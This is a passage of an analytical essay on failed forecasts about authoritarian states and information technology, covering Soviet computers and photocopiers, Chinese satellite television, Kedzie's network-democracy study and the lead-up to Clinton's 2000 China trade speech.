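# Why forecasts that authoritarian states would shun disruptive technology keep failing

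## The dictator's dilemma and how to judge a forecast

The dictator's dilemma is the claim that an authoritarian ruler must either admit a new information technology and risk losing control, or restrict it and fall behind economically and militarily. Since the 1980s, politicians, scholars and technologists have used it to make predictions about photocopiers, personal computers, satellite television, the internet, social media and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). Some predicted that rulers would keep the technology out. Others predicted that restrictions would cripple the economy, or that the technology would bring down the government. Many of the best-known predictions turned out wrong, and people still make similar ones.

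Soviet photocopiers show the difficulty on a small scale. In the early 1970s the big factories of Kuibyshev, a Soviet city closed to foreigners, used their copiers for technical drawings. Valery Pavlukevich, who lived there, recalled in openDemocracy's *Samizdat in Samara* that people copied novels on the same machines after work (samizdat, "self-published", means underground literature). Most of the factories worked for the military, and an employee caught copying books went straight to the KGB, the secret police. Making a hundred copies of something by the banned novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn could mean prison, so people mostly typed political texts instead, a few carbon copies at a time.

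Factories needed copiers to reproduce drawings, but the same machines could also copy novels, so managers kept them and restricted access. At the archive where Pavlukevich worked, only trusted staff could use the copier. In 1987, the newspaper *Moscow News* had six Xerox machines in a back office, and anyone who wanted a copy needed a signature from an official who reviewed the material first. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, staff still got into the locked room after hours, and the reporter talked her way past the rule several times.

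### Two ideas with one name

Feldstein, in *How the Dictator’s Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders’ Choices*, an excerpt from his book on digital repression, asks how rulers can gain economically and politically from a digital society without giving up control. Kerr (2023), in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, dates the phrase "digital dictator's dilemma" to the late 2000s and early 2010s, but the idea is older. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, described it in 1986. Christopher Kedzie's study for the RAND Corporation, recommended in the blog post *The Emergent Dictator’s Dilemma* (2001), had used the words "Emergent Dictator's Dilemma" in its title some years before the post. Berghel (2016), in *The Dictator's (False) Dilemma*, calls the idea a persistent Cold War meme and questions whether rulers really face such a choice.

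The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the same name for a different problem, which he defined in a later summary as the insecurity every dictator feels about how much support he really has (Wintrobe 2001). A dictator can command applause, but commanded applause is not evidence of support. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) tells the story of the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every prize they had and begged him to sing after dinner, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

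*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a grimmer example. In late 1989 the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in another city. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and he evidently expected cheers. The crowd jeered, and four days later he was dead. On this account, repression affects a ruler's safety in two opposite ways. Police and informers can stop a revolt early, but they also frighten people into false displays of loyalty, so the ruler does not know when a revolt is coming. In a formal model that Gehlbach and colleagues published in 2026, which effect is stronger depends on how repressive the regime is.

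In the technology dilemma, citizens learn and say too much for the ruler's comfort, while in Wintrobe's the ruler learns too little. A network on which people complain may therefore make a government less secure in one respect but better informed, and Feldstein counts knowledge of public sentiment among the gains that tempt rulers to go digital. A forecaster who considers only the technology dilemma will overlook this motive and so overestimate the chance of a ban. Most of the famous forecasts rest on the technology dilemma, so the plain name "dictator's dilemma" is best kept for it.

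### Four kinds of forecast

If a dictator admits a disruptive technology, he risks losing control, and if he restricts it, his country falls behind. This dilemma doesn't predict which he will choose. Forecasters have made different assumptions about that choice, and their predictions fall into four kinds.

- A *refusal forecast* is a prediction that a state will keep a technology out.
- A *backwardness forecast* is a prediction that a state will restrict a technology so heavily that it falls behind.
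- A *destabilisation forecast* is a prediction that a technology, once admitted, will weaken or topple the regime.
- A *restraint forecast* is a prediction that a state will choose not to build the most powerful AI for fear of losing control of it.

People often hold more than one of these views, which makes it easy to treat the failure of one as the failure of all. If a government connects its population to the internet and blocks some foreign sites, a forecast that it would refuse the internet has already failed, but a forecast that the internet would destabilise it may still prove right ten years later. Feldstein, who thinks the trend favours governments, still lists Armenia, Sudan and The Gambia as places where online protest movements prevailed.

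Many people took it for granted that disruptive technology would destabilise authoritarian states. *How tech fuels authoritarians* (Axios, 2018) describes a decades-long presumption that people with ideas were "ticking time bombs inside authoritarian regimes". That presumption is open to doubt even in theory. *Information Revolutions and the Overthrow of Autocratic Regimes* (Edmond, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which a regime falls if enough citizens act against it, but can spend money on propaganda to make itself look harder to overthrow. The citizens are rational and know that the regime has reason to deceive them. Even so, once the underlying quality of their information is high enough, the regime becomes more likely to survive.

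Forecasts that a government will hold back from building the most powerful AI need to be judged separately. The official who locked the copier feared the person using it, whereas a government that held back would fear the AI itself. It could put chatbots into every school and ministry and still not build the most powerful systems. Wide use of ordinary AI is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of restraint, though it would disprove a forecast that the country would refuse AI altogether.

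### Four outcomes

Rulers can do more than admit or ban a technology, and a scale with only those two steps would misdescribe most of what they have done. Four steps are enough for most purposes.

A state *freely adopts* a technology when its people can get and use it much as people elsewhere do. Kerr notes that many nondemocratic governments left the internet uncensored, or censored it less thoroughly than older media, because they wanted economic growth and feared scaring off investors.

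A technology is *adopted with controls* when its use is widespread but the state filters, watches or licenses it. Kerr puts China and Saudi Arabia among the states that filtered and blocked. Feldstein reports that the Ethiopian state kept ownership of the telecom companies and slowed access when it saw a political need. The Thai government readily blocked websites and prosecuted critics but would not shut the internet down, because the economy depended on it. The strategy behind this outcome is *selective adoption*, taking up a technology in an altered form that keeps its benefits and limits its political risk.

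A state has *held back* a technology when it delays it or limits it to a few people, as with the archive copier for trusted staff. Kerr mentions high prices as another way to limit use.

Finally, a state has *refused* a technology when it keeps that technology out altogether. Kerr's closest case is North Korea, which tried to cut its citizens off from the global internet completely. If officials have a connection that citizens lack, "held back" is more accurate.

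Any such label needs a date, because the verdict on a prediction can depend on when someone checks it. Dmitry Medvedev, as president of Russia, had a Twitter account and toured Silicon Valley in 2010. By 2014 Vladimir Putin was calling the internet a "CIA project".

The outcome also settles which forecasts anyone can test:

| What the state did | Refusal forecast | Backwardness forecast | Destabilisation forecast |
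|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted freely | Wrong | No test | Full test |
| Adopted with controls | Wrong | Test, but a weak one if the controls are light | Partial test, since the controls may blunt the effect |
| Held back | Depends on the scope and date of the forecast | Test | Weak test |
| Refused | Right | Full test | No test |

A ruler who bans a technology confirms the forecast that he would refuse it, but he also prevents anyone from finding out whether it would have destabilised him.

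### The scoring rule

To score a forecast, one needs four facts: who made it, when, what observable event they predicted, and by what date.

The forecaster's name and the year matter because famous bad predictions are sometimes invented. Bill Gates is supposed to have said in 1981 that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody, but the technology columnist David Pogue reports that there is no evidence he did. The year also determines what the forecaster could have known.

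A forecast needs a clear event and a deadline before anyone can judge it. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares some old predictions. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements. Another, from 1964, expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" at some time between 1971 and 1991. That may have come true in one decade if "wide" means thousands of people, and in a much later one if it means billions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, thinks some of this vagueness has a purpose. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says prominent pundits have learned to appear to take risks without doing so, by describing a vivid scenario and leaving out the conditions, the time frame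 and the likelihood.

Tetlock's tournaments required a probability for each forecast. Politicians and columnists almost never give one, which limits what we can learn from judging any one of their forecasts right or wrong. If no ban comes, someone who was certain of one was wrong, but someone who thought it 70 percent likely may have judged the odds correctly.

Once the four facts are known, a forecast can receive one of four verdicts: *right*, *wrong*, *right for the wrong reason*, or *untestable*. Earlier graders used similar scales. Open Philanthropy (2017) describes how eight experts assessed a hundred forecasts from 1967 on a scale that ran from "Bingo" through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to "What?". "Not Yet" is a generous category, since almost any failed prediction might still come true one day. A deadline rules out that category, and the forecast has no verdict until the deadline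 passes.

A forecast should not be called untestable just because it is loosely worded. Open Philanthropy sensibly allows a grader to mark a vague forecast true or false if every reasonable reading of it gives the same result.

A forecast can get the event wrong even when much of its reasoning is good. In 2006 Pogue wrote that Apple would probably never make a mobile phone, because phone companies at the time interfered with every feature and Steve Jobs would not accept that. Pogue later said that his prediction had been wrong but his reasoning right. Jobs did refuse to accept the interference, and he avoided it by offering Cingular a five-year exclusive in return for control of the design. Pogue had seen a real conflict but did not foresee the deal that got around it. Forecasters who see a real conflict between a technology and a dictatorship can make the same mistake.

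### An invented forecast

Suppose that in 1994 an analyst writes of an imaginary country, "The regime will never allow mobile phones, because it cannot survive a telephone in every pocket." The forecast has an author and a year but no deadline, and because it uses the word "never", it can be proved wrong but not right. It also contains two predictions, that the regime will refuse mobile phones and that widespread ownership of them would bring it down, which need to be judged separately.

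A scorable version of the forecast would be: "By the end of 2004, fewer than 1% of people will have a legal mobile subscription, because the leadership fears that callers will organise protests." The year could then turn out in at least three ways.

In one case, a third of the population has phones, but each buyer had to show an identity card, and the police can read the text messages. The state has adopted the technology with controls, so the refusal forecast is wrong. The analyst might object that he didn't mean phones the police can read, but the event was named in advance to prevent him from redefining it later. If the government is still in power, the claim that it cannot survive also looks wrong so far. It is too early to judge that claim, though, because it had no deadline and the controls may have protected the rulers.

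In another case, the analyst was right. Only one person in two hundred has a phone, and according to the record, ministers turned down foreign operators on the advice of the secret police.

In the last case, the figure is again one in two hundred, but ministers had begged operators to come and none expected a profit in such a poor country. The forecast came true for reasons other than fear, so the verdict is "right for the wrong reason". Motives are harder to establish than subscription figures, but it helps to compare the country with equally poor ones that have elected governments, and to check whether the state also shut out technologies with no political use. The motive matters because a forecast that came true through poverty is no guide to what a rich dictatorship will do.

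### Whether the forecasts really keep failing

The claim that these forecasts keep failing is a generalisation about the past, and it needs testing as much as the forecasts do. People retell spectacular mistakes more often than a cautious analyst's correct prediction that a government would ban something. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal on both sides, with sceptics listing embarrassing failures and believers listing predictions that look prescient in hindsight. A fair count therefore has to include the states that did refuse a technology and the forecasters who expected them to.

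The failure of these forecasts should be judged against the general record of forecasting, which is poor. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), a team led by Fye found in 2013 that technology forecasts reaching up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time, and those reaching eleven years or more only 14 percent. Accuracy also varies by field. Of the forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. In an older collection by George Wise, summarised in *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, accuracy ranged from 18 percent for housing technology to 78 percent in the best area. These figures are for forecasts about inventions, and a ruler's decisions may be harder or easier to predict. Still, they show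 that a handful of misses over several decades would not be enough to conclude that forecasts about dictatorships are unusually bad.

The more useful comparison is with the *base rate*, or how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If authoritarian states had refused only one new information technology in twenty, someone who knew nothing about the subject could have forecast adoption every time and been right 95 percent of the time. Analysts who forecast refusal after close study would have done worse. If the states had refused one in three, the analysts' mistakes would look much more forgivable.

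## Computers and photocopiers in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is an awkward first example of a failed forecast, because its collapse seems to support the forecasters. In the 1980s American leaders said that communist rulers could not keep up in computing without giving up some control, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet state had ceased to exist. But the forecasters had made several different predictions, the most famous being that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism, and hardly anyone in the Soviet Union owned a computer when the state fell.

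### The choice Shultz described

George Shultz set out his version of the dilemma twice in 1986. In Paris in March, he argued in *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information* that innovation depends on individuals who are free to take risks, and that the science of the future would depend on access to large stores of data. But communist governments relied on controlling what people read, watched and heard, and most kept even photocopiers locked up. Their leaders therefore faced an "agonizing choice" between opening their societies and falling further behind the West. He suspected that in practice they had no choice, and hoped that competition would force them to grant more liberty.

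In September, Shultz asked in *Progress, Freedom, and Responsibility*, his speech at Harvard's 350th anniversary, how a system that kept its photocopiers under surveillance could exploit video recorders and personal computers. He said it might already be too late for such countries to catch up.

Shultz made two forecasts, neither with a deadline. He predicted that governments that kept their monopoly on information would fall behind, and that the fear of falling behind would push rulers into granting freedoms. He did not predict in either speech that Moscow would refuse computers, though his question about photocopiers is easy to interpret that way.

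Shultz also warned in the Paris speech, in words that now sound far-sighted, that free countries should not underestimate the ability of others to use new technologies "for repressive purposes". His example was the hijacking of a TWA airliner, in which terrorists had used Western news media to reach a world audience, so he was worried about the abuse of an open system. When he discussed the choice facing communist rulers, he did not consider what a secret police force might do with computers.

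### What the experts expected

On the day of Shultz's Harvard speech, four specialists at a campus symposium all called his claim about Soviet technology inaccurate, according to Cohen's report in Harvard's student newspaper, *More Intelligence Needed*. The four were the sociologist Daniel Bell, the former IBM executive Lewis Branscomb, Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the applied mathematician Anthony Oettinger. Cohen quotes only Oettinger on this claim: "Soviet science will not be backward because it is under controlled systems." Oettinger may have meant that Soviet science would keep up despite the controls, or that the controls would not be to blame if it lagged. He also thought that the Soviet drive for technology could foster democracy, because officials would have to consult more people.

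Two months later, executives, academics and officials met for two days at Airlie House in Virginia, under the auspices of the Director of Central Intelligence, to discuss the same subject. Agency staff wrote up their conclusions in the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987). These conclusions are much easier to check than a speech because many of them have dates. Four of them are relevant here.

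- In 1995 the Soviet Union would probably still be five to ten years behind the West in information technology. It would do better in telecommunications, where a national campaign could help, and worse in software.
- Personal computers would make few inroads into Soviet homes through at least the early 1990s.
- Western broadcasts, video recorders, telephones and eventually computers would challenge state control, but the state could contain the threat if it gave up some of the benefits.
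- The country would not move from a party-run command system to a more pluralistic one.

The participants thought that Soviet leaders saw a way around Shultz's choice. Moscow could put computers into the army, the ministries and the factories, and do without many of the uses, such as banking and retailing, that had spread them in the West. It could limit the number of microcomputers and printers and leave the rest to the KGB. Of the unemployment and alienation that computers supposedly caused under capitalism, one Soviet official assured the public, "We, of course, do not have these problems and cannot have them."

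The participants mostly agreed with Shultz about the economic cost of this strategy. They thought that nobody could impose an information revolution from the top, and that a system which penalised innovation would keep lagging. They expected the country to "muddle through".

They also described two darker scenarios from other writers and set them aside. In one, networks would suddenly spread faster than the censors could follow. In the other, a quarrel between conservatives and modernisers would end in either dramatic liberalisation or a violent crackdown. Rex Malik, the most alarmed of these writers, wrote in 1984 about whether the Soviet Union could survive the information age. He called the rulers' position an "agonizing dilemma", close to the phrase Shultz used two years later.

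### Plans and deliveries

Soviet leaders had already decided to adopt the computer. In January 1985 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved a programme to spread computers through the economy by the year 2000. In March it ordered schools to teach computing on a large scale. According to Afinogenov's *Andrei Ershov and the Soviet Information Age* (2013), Mikhail Gorbachev wrote the order himself, days before he became leader. Andrei Ershov, the programmer who ran the campaign, wanted every pupil to learn to think in algorithms, and hoped computer literacy would rank with electrification among the great Soviet undertakings.

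According to the CIA conference report, Soviet plans called for output of 1.1 million personal computers by 1990, from an industry that had made virtually none before the mid-1980s. Schools were to receive 500,000 computers by 1990 and 5 million by 2000.

The Soviet Union started with very few computers. *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program*, a secret CIA assessment from November 1985, reports what Soviet officials had said about production. Ershov expected schools to receive a little over 1,300 machines that year. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, said the whole country produced only "dozens" a year. The CIA analysts thought industry would deliver a few thousand. They calculated that even with some foreign machines added, about 265 schools would have computers, less than one percent of the total. IBM alone had sold 1.5 million personal computers in 1984.

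The main Soviet model, the Agat, was a copy of the Apple II that ran 15 to 30 percent slower and often broke down. In *A Chip in the Curtain*, Wellman (1989) reports that the Soviet trade organisation quoted a visiting American surgeon $17,000 for one, about ten times the price of an Apple. A later estimate put the machine's value at $5,000. By then, Wellman writes, high costs and poor quality had led the Soviet Union to abandon mass production.

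Output did not recover in time. Nikolai Gorshkov, who headed a new state committee for computing, planned in the later 1980s for tens of thousands of computers a year. Even 90,000 a year for five years would have come to 450,000, well under half of the target. Afinogenov writes that Soviet industry made hardly any personal computers before the end of the 1980s. (Wellman's own comparison makes the gap look even wider than it was, because he sets planned Soviet production for one year against the 38.4 million computers of all kinds already in use in the United States.)

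The school course began on time in autumn 1985, but most schools taught it without computers. Pupils wrote algorithms on paper in a notation that resembled code. According to Afinogenov, their interest fell by 80 percent once they found that the course used no computers or real programming languages. The government imported Yamaha computers, but they were too few and too expensive. Pupils also lost interest in schools that had computers, and Ministry of Health guidelines limited each child to 20 minutes at the screen a week. Officials and other programmers attacked Ershov's textbook as too hard and already out of date, since most people would soon be using ready-made programs. The campaign had collapsed by 1991.

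### Unwilling or unable

A government is *unwilling* when it could have a technology but holds back because its leaders fear what people will do with it. It is *unable* when its leaders want the technology but cannot make it, buy it or keep it running. An outside observer sees a classroom without a computer in either case, but only unwillingness supports the idea that dictators shun technology.

The fear of personal computers was real. In 1985, CIA analysts expected Soviet party and police officials to oppose their spread, because a computer with a printer could serve as a small printing press and transform samizdat. Factory managers might also use the machines to challenge planners' quotas. One institute director, Yuri Nesterikhin, preferred large shared computers, which officials could supervise more easily, and the party journal *Kommunist* warned against "computer fetishism".

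However, the people with these fears did not get their way with the leadership, which was not afraid of computer skills. It ordered every school to teach programming and let the country's leading popular science magazine, *Nauka i zhizn'*, run a school for beginners from June 1985, with projects that sometimes required a soldering iron. Fear is clearer in how officials planned to use the machines. The Soviet buyers who approached Western firms wanted sets of 16 to 20 linked computers, with a teacher's station for monitoring the pupils and one printer for the whole room. This selective adoption would probably have made classroom computers acceptable to the police, but the classrooms still did not get them.

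Technology that posed no political danger, such as pocket calculators, can help separate the motives. According to the CIA conference report, Soviet industry could have supplied engineers with calculators in large numbers but made only a few elementary models. The conference participants may have overstated this shortage, since Afinogenov describes programmable calculators as widely available, and the magazine lessons relied on them.

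The automated management systems that the state installed from the early 1970s are a better test, because they promised planners more control over the economy. If political fear had been the main obstacle to computing, these systems should have flourished. Instead, new installations in ministries fell from 168 between 1971 and 1975 to 92 in the next five years and 60 in the five after that. New systems for whole enterprises fell from 838 to 296 over the same period. Only the systems that controlled factory machinery multiplied. In the 1960s planners had hoped to link entire industries by computer network, but by 1986 they had settled for what the conference report calls islands of automation. The participants blamed incentives, since a manager had little to gain from automating his plant's management and took a risk if he tried.

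Rivalry and poor coordination between ministries made matters worse. Several ministries, including those for radio and for electronics, offered their own hardware for the schools. According to Afinogenov, every proposal had serious defects and no ministry could deliver enough machines. The leadership recognised the problem. Wellman quotes Gorshkov as saying that the first task of his committee, founded in 1986, was to "unify the efforts of the ministries and departments". But the conference participants saw mostly new oversight bodies and standards, and little change in what the factories produced.

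Western export controls also played a part, though a limited one. In January 1985 COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated these controls, stopped requiring licenses for simple eight-bit computers, the kind that schools needed. Soviet buyers could then have ordered them in large numbers, but Moscow ordered only 4,000 from a Japanese trading company, and CIA analysts expected it to stop at about 5,000 for the school year. They cited a shortage of hard currency, the difficulty of servicing foreign machines and a wish to protect domestic industry. The controls did block what Soviet planners wanted most, a complete Western-built factory for more powerful sixteen-bit computers, whose processors could also guide weapons.

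In the summer of 1989 Washington went much further and loosened its export controls on computers ten times as powerful as those firms could already ship freely. Time reported that Taiwan and Singapore were already selling fairly advanced computers to the Soviet bloc, and that an Apple spokesman did not expect large sales because the buyers lacked hard currency.

For computers, then, the evidence points mainly to inability. A defender of Shultz could fairly reply, and the CIA conference would have agreed, that the planning system failed because the party chose not to give up its command of the economy. That is right about the root of the problem, but it changes the argument. A ruler's hold on the economy, which private business threatens, is separate from his hold on opinion, which the printer threatens, and he can give up one without the other. The conference participants recognized this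 when they doubted that Moscow would accept a "Chinese-style trade-off", in which the state relaxed central control for the sake of growth. Shultz had treated free markets and free speech as parts of one system, so his speeches did not cover a country that wanted only the markets.

Photocopiers were a different matter. Factories and offices had them, but the state was unwilling to let people use them freely, and officials were still restricting access in 1987. The Soviet Union also cut off direct dialling to other countries in 1982. Forecasters who expected fear to govern Soviet policy were right about photocopiers and telephones, which let one person reach many others or reach foreigners. They were wrong to extend the lesson to computers, which the leaders also wanted for their factories and weapons.

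### Scores

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shultz, 1986: closed societies will fall further behind | The lag persisted, mainly because of planning and industry | Right, partly for the wrong reason |
| Shultz, 1986: competition may force rulers to expand liberties | Gorbachev expanded them, partly to revive the economy | Right for the Soviet Union |
| Oettinger in Cohen, 1986: Soviet science "will not be backward because it is under controlled systems" | It stayed behind, with the controls a minor cause | Untestable, since the two readings give opposite results |
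| CIA analysts, 1985: problems will frustrate the school programme for several years | It collapsed by 1991 | Right |
| CIA analysts, 1985: industry will soon mass-produce simple school computers | It did not | Wrong |
| CIA conference, 1986: five to ten years behind in 1995 | Still behind in 1991, when the state dissolved | Right as far as anyone could test it |
| CIA conference, 1986: few home computers through the early 1990s | Home computers stayed rare | Right |
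| CIA conference, 1986: the state can contain technological threats to its control | The state lost control, but computers had barely spread | Untestable for computers |
| CIA conference, 1986: no move to pluralism | Contested elections in 1989, end of the party's legal monopoly in 1990 | Wrong |
| Soviet plan: 1.1 million personal computers by 1990 | Hardly any before the end of the decade | Wrong |

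Estimates of the lag varied widely. For 1985 alone, American intelligence estimates ran from four to ten years, while Wellman cites estimates of ten to fifteen. Whether a forecast of "five to ten" was right therefore depends on which estimate is used. The participants also forecast, more concretely, that the Soviet Union of 1995 would have roughly the technology that the United States had in 1986. Nobody could check this because the Soviet Union no longer existed by then.

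The conference's predictions were most accurate where its members assumed that little would change. Computers stayed scarce and software stayed poor, as they had predicted. But the same assumption led them to expect "little change in the governing political and social institutions", which was badly wrong. They had set aside two other scenarios. The one in which conservatives and modernisers quarrelled came much closer to what happened. Gorbachev's reforms brought dramatic liberalisation, and hardliners attempted a crackdown in August 1991, which failed. The other scenario, in which networks overwhelmed the censors, did not happen because the Soviet Union had too few networks.

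### The microchip and 1991

Ronald Reagan's statements on this subject differed between 1988 and 1989. In *Address at Moscow State University*, delivered on 31 May 1988, Reagan (1988) used the silicon chip as a symbol of a peaceful revolution and told the students that the key to progress was freedom. He argued that government planners could never replace millions of individuals working on their own ideas. This was a friendlier version of Shultz's argument. He did not predict that the Soviet system would fall, and he said that he would like to see a "growing, exuberant, exporting Soviet Union". *Reagan to Soviets*, in the Los Angeles Times, noted that his reasons for greater freedom closely matched Gorbachev's case for glasnost (openness) and perestroika (restructuring).

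Three days later, at the Guildhall in London, Reagan called Gorbachev "a serious man seeking serious reform" and warned that there might be setbacks (Reagan 1988, *Remarks to Members of the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London*).

Reagan delivered the famous line at the Guildhall in London in 1989, a year after his earlier speech there and after he had left office: "The Goliath of totalitarianism will be brought down by the David of the microchip." The quotation appears in RealClearPolicy's *The Rise of the Internet & the New Age of Totalitarianism* (2019), an excerpt from an essay by Fred Turner, a professor of communication at Stanford. Turner also attributes to the 1989 speech two phrases about a new era and "peace and freedom for all" that Reagan had used at the Guildhall in 1988. The difference matters for scoring because Reagan expressed a hope in 1988 but was forecasting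 destabilisation by 1989. LBC/IRN's archive record, *Ronald Reagan speech at Guildhall in London* (1989), dates the later lecture to 13 June and summarises its message as an "irrepressible march towards democracy" in the communist world.

The timing seems to support Reagan. The Berlin Wall opened within five months of the speech, and the Soviet Union dissolved two and a half years after it. Turner writes that nearly everyone at the time thought Reagan was right. The experts at Airlie House had not thought so in 1986, and they were wrong about the system's survival.

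Reagan's forecast, however, also named a cause. If computers in the hands of citizens had weakened the Soviet regime, they should have spread before it lost its grip, but the regime lost its grip first. The CIA conference report describes the national press printing franker criticism of officials and more statistics on sensitive subjects by 1986, when almost no school had a computer. Gorbachev's policy of openness reached people through newspapers and television that the party already owned.

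Reagan's wider claim about a "communications revolution" has more support. The conference participants thought that foreign radio stations had forced Soviet leaders to be more forthright about the Chernobyl disaster and about the Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983. They estimated that Soviet homes already held 300,000 video recorders. But shortwave radio was decades old, and the Soviet state had been jamming foreign broadcasts for years without collapsing.

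The microchip had a stronger influence on the leaders themselves. Gorbachev expected computers, robots and automated machine tools to help him reverse a long decline in growth. His generals worried about Western guided weapons and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, which depended on fast computing. Bradley Hosmer, the general who headed the National Defense University, wrote in a foreword to Wellman's book that the West's technological progress was influencing Soviet reform, "if not driving" it. On this view, chips in American weapons and factories helped persuade Soviet leaders that they had to change, and the changes then got out of their control.

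That is a good argument for Shultz's second forecast, that competition would push rulers into granting freedoms. It supports Reagan's forecast less well, since it gives citizens with computers no role and does not explain why reform ended in collapse. National movements in the Soviet republics and a failing economy were major causes of the collapse. The microchip forecast was right about the Soviet Union's fall but wrong about the cause. It set no deadline for the communist world as a whole. According to LBC/IRN's *Ronald Reagan on democracy for China* (1989), Reagan used the same lecture to plead for democracy in China, where the army had crushed the protests in Beijing nine days earlier.

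## Satellite television and the internet in China

Reagan's forecast that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism also applied to China, which is a fairer test of it than the Soviet Union because hardly any Soviet citizens had a computer when their state fell. More than a billion people in China have gone online under the Communist Party, which still governs in 2026. The best-known Western forecasts about China were that satellite television and the internet would arrive and weaken the party's control, not that Beijing would keep them out.

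### Murdoch and the satellite dish

In September 1993 Rupert Murdoch, the media owner who had recently bought the Hong Kong satellite broadcaster Star TV, said in London that advances in telecommunications "have proved" to be "an unambiguous threat to totalitarian regimes everywhere", according to the essay *Bourgeois media and totalitarian dictatorships*, which quotes the Financial Times. He was describing the past at least as much as predicting the future. Taiwan Review's *Business Is Beaming* (1994) and Time's *Testing Beijing's Limits* report the remark more narrowly, as being about satellite television. Murdoch did praise satellite television that month, calling it "a key factor in the enormous spread of freedom", according to Eyal's *Look what happened in Asia*.

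Within weeks, the Chinese government banned individuals and "work units" (state businesses, offices and housing blocks) from installing or using satellite dishes, as The Independent reported that year. By November, according to Taiwan Review, the government had also limited cable companies to satellite programmes made on the mainland. The magazine attributed the ban both to Murdoch's remark and to foreign broadcasts into China.

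At the end of 1993, China appeared to have refused satellite television, at least through private dishes. By 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Launches Get-Tough Policy on Foreign Satellite TV Programming*, illegal dishes and decoder boxes abounded, and at least 15 foreign broadcasters had official approval. Cable operators commonly picked up satellite signals and passed them on, so people without dishes could watch "Baywatch". The authorities published the 1993 ban in the Beijing Daily and again sent police to seize dishes. China had adopted satellite television with controls that were often evaded.

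Murdoch began repairing his relations with Beijing. In April 1994 Star TV dropped the BBC's news channel. Time reports that China's leaders had demanded the removal after the BBC aired a programme critical of Mao Zedong, and that Murdoch later had his publishing house drop a book by Chris Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong. He also started ChinaByte, a web service that translated Western information about the internet into Chinese. The Mail & Guardian hailed it as "a digital glasnost", but noted that censorship of politics and pornography would continue.

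These concessions earned Murdoch little. In 2005 regulators blocked his company's plan for a television channel in China, according to CECC's *Government Regulators Block Foreign Access to China's Media Market* (2005), a notice from the congressional commission that monitors human rights in China. He complained that year that his efforts had "hit a brick wall", according to WARC, a marketing news service. When he spoke earlier of freedom, he had assumed that broadcasters would keep carrying the programmes that dictators feared. But a broadcaster that wants a licence has a reason to remove them, so the government did not need to jam a channel that its owner was willing to drop.

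### Kedzie's correlation

Christopher Kedzie, then a doctoral fellow at RAND, tried to test the hopes about computer networks statistically. His *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity* (1995) compared whole countries, whereas earlier evidence had consisted mostly of stories, such as the faxes that rallied demonstrators in Beijing in 1989 and the emails sent from the besieged Russian parliament building during the failed coup of 1991.

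He measured democracy by averaging the 1993–94 ratings for political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American monitoring organisation, and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 100. For connections he counted the nodes per head on the four main networks that carried email: the internet, BITNET, UUCP and FidoNet. On each network, a country scored 0 if it had no nodes, and otherwise from 1 for the lowest quarter of the ranking to 4 for the highest. The four scores added up to a total between 0 and 16.

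Network connections correlated with democracy more strongly than income, schooling, life expectancy or any other factor Kedzie tested. The correlation between income per head and democracy was 0.16 lower. In a regression, which estimates the contribution of one factor while holding others constant, each extra point of connection went with a democracy rating about 5 percent higher. A model with only a few factors accounted for more than half of the variation in democracy ratings among 140 countries.

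Kedzie knew that networks and democracy could be correlated because networks spread democracy, because democracies welcome networks, or because wealth brings both. He wrote that it might be "premature" to infer a cause from the correlation alone, and he used two-stage least squares to separate the possibilities. He first predicted each country's network score from literacy and the number of telephone lines per head, then checked whether the predicted scores still correlated with democracy. They did, and democracy did not seem to affect networks in return. He took this as support for the view that networks promote democracy.

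The technique gives the right answer only if literacy and telephones affect democracy solely through computer networks. That is hard to believe, since literate people can follow a newspaper and people with telephones can organise a strike. Kedzie had a similar problem when he added income to the system. He used schooling to predict wealth, assuming that schooling influenced democracy only by making countries richer, although he had written earlier in the paper that an educated public might intervene in politics directly.

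Two other features of the data made it hard to tell whether networks promoted democracy. The correlation between network connections and income was 0.84, so the countries with many networks were mostly rich, and there were few poor, connected countries to compare them with. The data also came from a single point in time, with network counts from October 1993, two to four years after communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Kedzie found the strongest link between networks and democracy in the former communist countries and Africa, where democracy was new, and he thought this made a causal effect more likely. But a country that had just opened its politics had usually just opened its borders to foreign networks too, and data collected at one point afterwards cannot show which change came first.

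Kedzie nevertheless argued that international communication deserved at least as high a priority as economic aid. A RAND report he co-wrote the same year went further and recommended that the United States support connections abroad, because they were "likely to have a positive influence on democratization". The passage is in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. Kedzie also predicted that governments that tried to squelch the new technologies would do so "at the peril of economic growth".

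### Clinton's speech

On 8 March 2000 President Bill Clinton sent Congress a bill to give China permanent normal trading status. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States had negotiated terms that would open Chinese markets. Congress could not stop China from joining, but it could decide whether American firms would get the full benefit. Clinton defended the bill the same day in a speech at a school of international relations in Washington. CFR Education's *Clinton on China and the WTO, 2000* describes the speech as the clearest statement of his theory that trade would liberalise Chinese politics.

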